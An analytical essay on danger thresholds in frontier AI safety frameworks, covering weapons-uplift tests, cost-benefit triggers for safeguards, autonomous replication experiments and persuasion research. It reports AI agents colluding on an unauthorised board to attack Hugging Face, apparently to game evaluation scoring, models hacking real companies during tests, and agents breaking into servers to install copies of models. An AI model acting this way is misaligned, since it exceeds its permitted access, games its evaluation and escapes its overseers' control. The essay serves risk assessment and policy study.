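| Attach safeguards | Users reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights; otherwise the developer neither releases nor stores the model |
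| Force a review | After six months, or sooner if a trial with human participants contradicts the test |

The description of the attacker strongly affects the result. With $5 million, the attacker might be able to hire an expert, and the model would add much less. If the scenario required a 50% chance of success instead of 10%, models could be far more capable before the safeguards applied. The primer gives 10% only as an example, in a footnote.

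Meta's framework also starts from the harm, an approach the Frontier Model Forum describes as an outcome-based threshold. Meta lists outcomes it must prevent and scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether a model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

To find the necessary abilities, researchers can run an experiment in which a human expert stands in for a future AI model. One group of novices works on a harmless task with an expert available by text message, and a control group works without one. The researchers learn where people get stuck and when advice helps them continue. If the expert makes no difference, the scenario is doubtful. Researchers can also turn the messages into realistic test questions, such as asking a model to diagnose a failed step from a photograph.

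Answering a question set like this is much easier than advising a real attacker, so Karnofsky recommends describing a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For this scenario, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Tests that are easier to run should cover skills that a model would need for the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but since no harder test is available to show this, the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model is dangerous.

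For models whose weights the developer intends to publish, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. Halfway between the novices' 30 and the experts' 80 is 55, but halfway from zero would be 40, so the rule needs a stated starting point. It also doesn't account for how fast models improve between tests.

Chance also affects the score. If a model answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Raman and colleagues note that a developer could compare either the average or the upper end of the interval with the threshold. In this case, only the average is below the 55% threshold. They recommend a larger sample when the interval includes the threshold. With 400 questions, the same success rate would give an interval of about 45% to 55%, and its upper end would fall just below the threshold.

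The safeguards need a separate test. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, a specialist team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get weapons advice from the protected model, and the developer considers the safeguards adequate only if the team fails. The commitment also covers how the weights are stored, because anyone who obtains them can remove the model's training to refuse. Publishing the weights would let anyone do this.

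A review should be able to raise or lower the threshold. Strict controls on DNA synthesis might make some weapons infeasible even with expert advice, which would justify a higher threshold. A cheap new way to retrain open models might justify a lower one. Without a scheduled review, a provisional number can stay in force for many years, as the tolerable intake for lead did.

### The Berkeley recommendations

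Raman and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Evidence about extreme harm is scarce, and a developer that waits for more may add safeguards only after the harm has happened. They would set strict thresholds early and adjust them as assessments improve. The table gives two of their recommendations and a template for making a threshold more exact.

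| Risk | Threshold | Still to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals | How much more useful is substantial |
| Cyber operations | The model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, and attackers' methods change faster than defences | Which attacks count, and how to measure the pace of defence |
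| Automated AI research (template) | The model speeds up machine-learning development by y%, with a z% rise in the likelihood of losing control | The values of y and z |

Raman and colleagues use "substantial" to mean more than detectable. For example, a 10% gain in accuracy alone might show up in a test without being significant. If every detectable gain counted as intolerable, a company would have a reason to run insensitive tests. Raman and colleagues want small gains to prompt more investigation instead.

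They set the threshold at a substantial increase in risk, to leave a margin before the increase becomes severe. For self-replication, they would set it several levels before the point where a model can replicate itself. Some thresholds should also be set without counting on a model's safeguards, because users can often get around them or train them away. It may make sense to draw a firm line earlier for weapons than for cyberattacks, since physical defences usually take longer to build than software patches.

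Their baseline for open models is also strict. A company can't recall published weights the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. They reject a baseline that moves with each open release, because the risk would gradually rise and nobody could reverse it.

Between their first draft in November 2024 and the final version in February 2025, Raman and colleagues extended their scope to gradual harms such as misinformation and large-scale discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment primer, by contrast, recommends if-then commitments mainly for a small number of distinct catastrophes. It suggests that society may handle harms that build up through many small incidents better by noticing and responding to them.

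The primer's position is more convincing for a threshold that a developer must apply before release. The Berkeley template for misinformation measures how many people false claims reach and how much those people engage with them. A developer can observe this only once people are using the model. Such a threshold could limit the damage, but it would not meet the Berkeley paper's aim of preventing intolerable harm before it occurs.

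### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, use two lines for each risk. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's first report of results under the framework, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks an intolerable threshold. In the invented weapons example, the yellow line could be at 55 and the red line at 80, the experts' average.

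The laboratory's analysts consider where people will use a model, who or what might cause the harm, and which capability would enable it. They can therefore treat the same score differently for a closed research tool than for a public agent with internet access.

The website for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists version 1.5 as current and describes it as an incremental update. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published the accompanying results in February in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They chose 13 models to assess, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several leading Chinese models. The update covers five of the original seven areas, with no new assessments of biological and chemical risks or of collusion between AI agents.

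Their reasons for updating are good examples of evidence that should force a review. Models had become better at reasoning and coding, and more of them were acting as autonomous agents. Researchers had identified new types of risk. By late 2025, open models also accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Safeguards that depend on a developer controlling access are less effective when many people use models that anyone can download.

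The two reports were about seven months apart. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months, so it would have doubled once between the reports. At METR's later estimate of a doubling time of 89 days, it would have grown about fivefold. A review date based on the slower estimate could therefore be too late if the faster one is right.

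Liu and colleagues also added 17 more complex scenarios to their test of autonomous cyberattacks, bringing the total to 32 environments. If a yellow line were set as a success rate on the old scenarios and the percentage stayed the same on the harder set, more capable models would stay below it. The developer would need to run some models on both sets to work out where to set the new line.

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform and released its second version in July 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

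### When to act on an uncertain danger

A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has to decide how likely the danger must be to justify safeguards. According to Karnofsky, safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the benefits lost by delaying or restricting useful applications.

A short formula expresses the same idea. Let p be the probability that the model causes a loss L if the developer adds no safeguards. The safeguards cost C and prevent a share e of the loss. Without them the expected loss is pL. With them it is p(1 − e)L, and the developer also pays C. The safeguards are therefore worth their cost when:

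C + p(1 − e)L < pL, or p > C/(eL)

Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion and the loss would be $50 billion. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, the developer should adopt them once the probability of the loss exceeds 1/50, or 2%. If they would prevent only half of it, or $25 billion, the threshold rises to 1/25, or 4%.

A higher trigger does not make the model safer. At a probability of 10%, the half-effective safeguards easily pass the test but leave an expected loss of $2.5 billion. The developer should then compare these safeguards with stronger options, including withholding the model, each with its own C and e.

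The formula can also show when a cheaper option is enough. If a basic filter costs $0.2 billion and prevents 40% of the loss, it is worth having at probabilities above 1%. Replacing it with the complete safeguards costs another $0.8 billion and prevents another $30 billion of loss, so upgrading is worthwhile only above about 2.7%.

The size of the loss is often the most disputed input. The next table keeps the cost at $1 billion.

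| Loss | Trigger if safeguards prevent all of it | Trigger if they prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (estimated damage from the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017) | 10% | 20% |
| $50 billion | 2% | 4% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 2% |
| $13.8 trillion (estimated output lost to Covid-19 by 2024) | 0.007% | 0.014% |

The triggers in each column differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Analysts who agree about a model's abilities could therefore disagree about whether to act because they have different disasters in mind. The table also omits deaths unless someone assigns them a monetary value.

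Like other cost-benefit analysis, the formula doesn't account for who bears the costs and losses. Suppose the developer pays the full $1 billion for safeguards but expects to bear only $5 billion of a $50 billion loss, through lawsuits and lost business. Even if it applies the formula honestly to its own accounts, it will act too late, because its trigger will be 20%, ten times the 2% that would be right for society as a whole.

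Tests don't measure p directly either, because a model may have the ability without causing the loss. If the ability would lead to the loss one time in ten, a 2% chance of the loss corresponds to a 20% chance that the model has the ability. To justify the threshold of 55 in the weapons example, the developer would have to argue that a model scoring 55 reaches the trigger. Nobody has the data to make that argument properly, so the halfway rule is used as a substitute.

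The share of the loss that safeguards prevent, e, also depends on other companies. If attackers can switch to a rival's equally capable model, even perfect safeguards on one model may prevent only a tenth of the loss, and the trigger rises from 2% to 20%. Companies that all make this calculation could all decide not to add safeguards.

The 2% threshold also doesn't account for the time needed to build safeguards. If they take a year to build, the developer has to start before the probability reaches 2%, based on a forecast. It may also be worth paying for a better test first if the result could change the decision.

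Finally, the formula treats a 2% chance of losing $50 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion. People may reasonably pay more than $1 billion to remove that chance if they could not recover from the loss. Raman and colleagues go further and call intolerable risks absolute, meaning that no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to prevent them. They accept weighing costs and benefits only for risks below that level. Somebody still has to set the level, and the formula at least shows what each choice would cost.

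### Are provisional numbers worth having?

The best reason to set a number early is that safeguards take time to build. A company that expects its models to reach 55 in a year can work out how many security staff to hire now. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic said that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of preparing its ASL-3 safeguards in time. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that risk management should develop through early release and iteration, as AI products do. If companies wait for thorough research before committing to anything, models could become dangerous in the meantime.

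Numerical thresholds also make companies easier to compare. Outsiders can tell which of two companies is stricter if one acts at a score of 55 and the other at 70 on the same test, provided both put similar effort into elicitation, but not if both simply promise to act on "meaningful" assistance. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation SaferAI, want AI developers to adopt quantitative metrics and clearly defined thresholds, as part of a framework modelled on risk management in other industries.

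Errors are also easier to spot in a numerical threshold than in a vague one. If a trial showed that a model scoring 45 gave novices dangerous help, everyone could see that a threshold of 55 was too high. But a company that had promised to act once a model gave "meaningful help" could reply that it never considered this help meaningful.

There is a serious risk that readers will mistake a figure such as 55 for a measurement when it is mostly a judgement, especially once it appears in a summary without its assumptions. A verbal threshold also involves judgement, but that judgement is harder to examine. The developer can reduce the false precision by publishing the range of thresholds it considered and the reasons for its choice. If even a rough range would be a guess, it can label the threshold exploratory, as Google DeepMind has done for manipulation.

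Anchoring is harder to deal with. People who estimate an uncertain quantity tend to stay close to the first figure they see, even if it was arbitrary. The 10% in the primer's footnote could become a standard because it was there first. One remedy is to have reviewers make their own estimates before they see the existing threshold. Another is to give the threshold an expiry date, after which a stricter default applies unless the company renews it.

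Revising a threshold is also risky, because companies have sometimes altered thresholds as their models approached them. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers should behave as if they had written their commitments a few years ago. It suggests that someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, which models have now shown. The argument is a useful check on standards that loosen as people get used to new abilities. It works less well as a binding rule, because a commitment from 2020 could have rested on a poor threat model, and deceptive behaviour in an experiment may not lead to severe harm.

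A company should be able to correct such a mistake, but it should have to explain the change. Stelling and colleagues found that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. With a numerical threshold, they can at least see whether it was raised or lowered.

A developer that wants to stay below 55 could also train its model to fail the 100 questions while leaving its ability to advise an attacker mostly intact. It might do this without intending to cheat, for instance by removing exactly the knowledge that the test covers. Outside testers can keep the questions secret, replace them regularly, and occasionally run the limit eval to check that low scores still mean what they used to. The limit eval is the most informative of these safeguards, but each run requires recruiting amateurs and supervising them in a laboratory,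 perhaps for months, while the developer waits to release its model.

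## Autonomous replication

A model can replicate autonomously if it can obtain resources, run copies of itself and keep them running without human help. Developers worry about this mainly because it could make other dangers hard to stop. A company can switch off a model that runs only in its own data centre, but if copies are running on machines nobody knows about, somebody has to find and disable every one.

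*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that some systems might replicate widely while being far from able to cause large-scale damage. A weak model that copied itself across thousands of television boxes might only be a nuisance, but a model skilled at hacking would be much worse if it did the same.

### The parts of the capability

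The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations the institute built to test the skills a model would need to replicate autonomously. The evaluations fall into four groups.

| Part | What the model has to do | A typical obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Pay for a server or take over someone else's | Identity checks at banks and cloud providers |
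| Weights | Steal or download a model's weights | The developer's security, unless anyone can download the model |
| Running copies | Install the model on new hardware and start it | Too little memory, or unfamiliar equipment |
| Persisting | Keep the copies running | Owners who notice them and shut them down |

How hard these parts are depends on what counts as a copy. One model tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has weights that take up about 119 gigabytes. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post, notes that small text files of around 50 kilobytes define agents such as OpenClaw. An agent that copies only those files moves less than a two-millionth as much data, but it still needs a model to run on. If that model belongs to a company, the company can cut off access.

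*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a broader definition, which counts a new member of an AI population once it is active and can help add others. The new member might be a copy of the original model, a different model that anyone can download, or an agent that was already running and joined. Copying the weights to another machine does not count until an agent is working there. A threshold that covered only copied weights would miss the other ways the population can grow.

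### Why a single score is not enough

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at three of the four parts of autonomous replication and 10% of the time at the fourth. Its average score is 70%, but its chance of completing all four is only about 7% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Perfecting the three stronger parts would raise that only to 10%. The weakest part also differs between models. For a closed model, it may be obtaining the weights, but that part is easy for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

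Success also depends on the defences the model meets, and a population can die out even if copying often works. Crawley and Tanaka model this by comparing the copies added in a period with the copies lost. Dividing one by the other gives a reproduction rate, the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it is shut down:

reproduction rate = (chance that an attempt succeeds × copies added per success) ÷ share of copies lost

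The population grows if the rate is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In this invented example, each copy makes one attempt a day, a tenth of attempts succeed, and each success adds two copies.

| Copies lost each day | Reproduction rate | What 1,000 copies become after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | About 370 |
| 20% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 15% | 1.33 | About 2,700 |

The model is equally capable in every row. For its population to grow, it would need to succeed in more than 12.5% of attempts against the fastest defenders, but only more than 7.5% against the slowest. A developer that tests only the model cannot tell which danger threshold applies.

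The size of the group can matter too. If agents share discoveries and divide up the work, a large group may succeed where a small one fails. Suppose N agents make one joint attempt a day, and their chance of success is:

p(N) = 1 − 0.95 × N^(−0.05)

In this example, which uses invented numbers in a formula of the same form as Crawley and Tanaka's model, a single agent succeeds 5% of the time and larger groups succeed more often. If each success doubles the population and defenders remove 20% of it a day, attempts have to succeed 20% of the time for the population to hold steady. The success rate reaches that level at about 31 agents. If defenders remove 25% a day, it takes about 113 agents to hold steady. Testers who tried ten agents would see the population die out and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe in any number.

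Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not use it to predict real populations. They assume that targets never run out and that a large group loses the same share of its members as a small one, although a large group may be easier to notice. Whatever the exact numbers, they recommend that developers test gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments and repeat the tests for each new generation of models.

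### The early thresholds and what replaced them

METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. That year, METR tested four simple agents on 12 tasks relevant to replication, and the agents completed only the easiest.

The first frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for autonomous replication anyway. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a numerical threshold, under which a model that succeeded on 50% of a set of test tasks counted as showing early signs of self-replication and needed ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy", and its highest level included surviving and replicating with minimal human direction. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

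Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer have a capability threshold for autonomous replication. Air and colleagues trace the change at Anthropic, which in 2024 turned its threshold into a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed replication from its capability thresholds. OpenAI made replication a Research Category in April 2025, so a high score no longer delays a release. Google DeepMind's current framework has no level for replication. The closest is its tracked level for models that might significantly undermine human control.

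All three companies do have thresholds for automated AI research. A very capable model that might also replicate could cross them, but they are a poor substitute for a replication threshold, because a model may be able to copy itself long before it can do a researcher's job. In the test by Air and colleagues, a model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip replicated in a third of its attempts.

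Other organisations still treat autonomous replication as a risk to assess. The EU's code of practice lists loss of control, to which replication could contribute, among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Liu and colleagues kept self-replication in their February 2026 update and added a scenario in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent has deployed, to test whether the agent responds by copying itself. This measures a model's inclination to replicate, while a capability threshold concerns its ability to do so. Both matter, but a person who wants to spread a model can instruct it to replicate, so a lack of inclination is only partial protection.

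### Tests of the separate parts

The UK AI Security Institute has tracked results on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations over time. Success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two frontier models by summer 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get copies running and to keep access to the machines.

The UK AI Security Institute warned that these tasks are simplified versions of what a model would face in the real world, where it would have to complete several in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed under those conditions and had seen no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously.

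A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on how many tries it is allowed. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten tries was enough. If every try at a task has the same chance of success, a model needs only about a 7% chance per try to reach 50%. The ten-try score is suitable if failed attempts go unnoticed, but the chance of success per try is more relevant if the first failure alerts a defender.

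Researchers at Fudan University made a much stronger claim, that AI systems had already crossed the red line of self-replication. In one of their experiments, described by Air and colleagues, a model with 32 billion parameters copied itself 70% of the time. But the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine. The experiment shows that a model can manage the installation, which is a real part of the capability, but not that it could pay for the machine, break into it, or keep a copy running there once the owner objected.

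Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of 19 studies on different aspects of losing control of AI in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right ability, covered all of it and would apply outside the laboratory. They called the evidence on replication "speculative" because the two studies on it pointed in opposite directions. That label describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

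The most realistic test of autonomous replication would be to release a model on the internet and see whether anyone could stop it, which no responsible researcher would do. For the most dangerous abilities, evidence from realistic conditions may therefore never be available before the harm occurs, even with more funding for tests.

### Tests of the whole sequence

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not combine, over long periods and in real environments, the abilities needed to escape human control. Three months later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the full replication process. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model there and get it to answer requests.

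| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The totals exclude attempts that a model refused, which makes them a better measure of ability. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its attempts, including refusals.

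The results for Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate how a model's weakest step can limit its ability to replicate. It gained full control of the target in all 37 attempts but failed to get a copy running in 31 of them. Its successor was slightly less consistent at breaking in but far better at the remaining steps. A test of hacking alone would have missed almost all of this improvement.

The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model. The Qwen models copied themselves, and one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. In a separate run, that model spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention.

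A larger Qwen model succeeded only 6% of the time by the third machine in a chain. If each attempt took an hour, a copy would need to survive for about 17 hours to make one new copy. Air and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, long enough for about 14 new copies. But this assumes that every copy could find a new, equally vulnerable server every hour, which nobody has tested.

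The test servers each had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack. The agents also needed powerful graphics chips, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought even moderate monitoring would make the results less frightening, because sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network is very easy to notice.

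Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The researchers present this as an upper limit, not a forecast.

Anthropic studied a much slower route in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the company's researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, and that it ran slowly. In a separate test, agents had to spread through eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials, while small models completed individual steps but could not combine them.

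Five trials are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for four successes out of five runs from about 28% to more than 99%. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the company also removed some security steps to simplify the tests. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the testers had launched the agents, told them to spread and left the targets without passwords, and concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". His criticism is fair when applied to the real world, but the trials are still useful for comparing models, since the small ones failed under the same easy conditions.

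Anthropic expects a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. It estimates that the number of infected devices would then double every few days. At one doubling every three days, that number would grow 16-fold in twelve days, whereas Palisade's simulated population grew 13,000-fold in twelve hours. Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about targets and hardware, which a developer cannot learn from a model's score.

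Many devices are insecure. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* cites an ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that included more than 1.8 million Android devices. Anthropic's researchers also raised the possibility of a powerful hacking model that breaches data centres quickly, or one that tricks people into paying for its computing power. These would each need different skills and face different defences, so one test could not cover them all. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, the company said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today.

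### Incidents outside test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Crawley and Tanaka treat this as a case of recruitment, in which a population grew because agents that were already running joined a shared effort.

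The incident is good evidence that large numbers of agents can cooperate without their developer's permission. It also shows that detection can be slow. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. With a delay that long, a population would lose members more slowly.

But recruitment is not the same as replication. OpenAI had started the agents and was paying for their computing power. The published findings do not show that the agents obtained their own weights, set up lasting copies elsewhere or could have kept running after OpenAI shut them down. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored, which is a different aim from survival.

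Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had compromised three real organisations during tests. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malicious software, which ran on 15 systems before its removal. The model itself did not spread. These incidents make it more plausible that a model could do the hacking and reach the outside systems involved in replication, but they are little evidence of whether it could run and maintain copies of itself.

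### Choosing between a flag, bounds and a provisional threshold

OpenAI already flags replication as a concern, and the evidence clearly supports doing at least that. It has not gone further because it considers the threat model immature. That reason is weaker than it was in April 2025, because researchers have since tested the whole replication sequence and begun to model how a population of copies would grow. A suitable trigger for making replication a Tracked Category would be a model completing the whole sequence against targets it had to find itself.

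Bounding the threshold would require one level at which a model clearly cannot sustain a population of copies and another at which it clearly can. For the lower level, a developer could require repeated failure against weak targets. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 attempts in Palisade's test, which puts the 95% upper limit on its success rate at about 3.5%. But GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded a third of the time, so developers can infer little about a model's successor from such a result.

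A danger threshold may not stay reliable even for the same model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test in which better software around small open-weight models made up for much of their weakness. Earlier researchers had dismissed such models as too weak to be a significant threat.

A developer could set the upper level at a population that keeps growing for several weeks in a closed network while skilled defenders try to remove it. None of the tests above comes close to showing this. Claude Opus 4.6 and even the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model exceed the lower level, but nobody has shown that they reach the upper one. Bounds can therefore clear some weak models but help little with the models that matter most.

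A provisional threshold could use the reproduction rate in such a network, with a stated mix of defences and groups of different sizes. The obvious limit is 1, but the alert threshold would have to be much lower. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the success rate of Anthropic's best model in Palisade's test rose about fivefold, from 16% to 81%. If the reproduction rate could also rise fivefold between two rounds of testing, the alert threshold should be about 0.2.

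A developer whose model reached the alert would need to test it against stronger defences. The developer could also tighten the security of the model's weights, limit how many agents run together and rehearse shutting them all down. For an open-weight model, any precautions would have to come before release.

The evidence justifies a provisional alert of this kind, but not treating a rate of 1 as a proven boundary between safe and dangerous. A model with a rate of 0.5 in the test network could have a rate above 1 on the internet if real defenders are slower, or close to zero if suitable machines are rare. The developer should therefore publish the defences it assumed, and rerun the test when those defences change or when a new model can run on much cheaper hardware.

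## Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is much easier to test than autonomous replication, because researchers can have volunteers talk to a model and ask for their opinions before and after. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in such experiments, yet AI developers still disagree about whether persuasion needs a capability threshold. The main difficulty is deciding when a change of opinion counts as severe harm.

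### Changing a mind and causing harm

Suppose two chatbots recommend the same savings fund to a customer. One explains the fees and past returns and answers her questions. The other tells her, falsely, that the offer closes at midnight and that all her neighbours have signed up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. By that definition, both chatbots are persuading her. Only the second is manipulating her, because it tries to get around her ability to reason. Manipulation can work by exploiting people's biases or misrepresenting the facts.

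Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation always harms the process, because it undermines a person's ability to decide for herself. It harms the outcome only if it succeeds and leaves her worse off. If a chatbot uses a false deadline to get a customer to invest in a fund that then does well, the only harm is to the process. A customer can also lose money without being manipulated, if an honest chatbot convinces her to invest and the fund collapses.

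A survey that finds a ten-point change in opinion cannot show by itself that anyone was manipulated or harmed. To establish severe harm, analysts would also need to know how people acted on their new opinions and how much damage followed.

### OpenAI's four levels and their removal

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded persuasion by comparing a model's output with what people can produce. OpenAI was concerned that a model could supply strong persuasion at almost no cost, when it normally takes a lot of human effort.

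| Level | What the model's output can match | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical article by a person, or a conversation with a randomly chosen individual | Similar to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
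| Critical | Persuasion strong enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | Could help someone control states or extract secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or lower. The company called all its thresholds speculative.

The step from Medium to High would have been very hard to test. Researchers can compare a model with a randomly chosen person, but OpenAI did not specify who counts as a country-wide change agent. A famous politician's influence also depends on her office, reputation and audience size, so a model could write better arguments than she does and still have far less influence.

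In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which of its five criteria they failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

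Persuasion seems most likely to fail two of the criteria. The first is severity, because few persuasion campaigns would plausibly do enough damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The second is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. People can change their minds back, although an election result usually stands for years even if many voters regret it.

### Google DeepMind's exploratory level

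Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite decision. Flynn and colleagues announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation because people could misuse models with powerful manipulative abilities. They presented it as an application of the company's earlier research on how AI manipulates people.

A model reaches the level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The definition does not list the situations or put a figure on "substantially". Evidence that a model changes beliefs would not be enough to show that it had reached the level, because the definition also requires that severe additional harm could reasonably result.

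In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind still labels its manipulation level "exploratory" and says it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. For models that reach this level, the company recommends the same security for the weights as at its critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks. It argues against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI made a similar argument about society's role when it dropped its persuasion category, but Google DeepMind kept a threshold and used the argument to decide how strict the safeguards should be.

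### Manipulation returns without a threshold

OpenAI had to address the subject again because the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in the EU and California. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including through election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

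OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and estimates the probability and severity of harm for each. It flags manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers and makes no such estimates for it. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Google DeepMind has a provisional threshold for manipulation, but not a numerical one.

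The new framework also sets a lower threshold for harm. It covers risks such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A fraud campaign could conceivably cause losses that large, but neither figure measures the harm from a manipulated election, so OpenAI would need a different measure for that.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

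One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by an average of 11.8 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also built a tool that generated at least 12 replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. It raised the effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A compute threshold would miss a small model adapted in this way.

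Tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect than many people fear. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained some models on details such as age and party affiliation. Personalization added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. But a single conversation is a limited test, because a chatbot that had talked to someone every day for a year would know far more about them.

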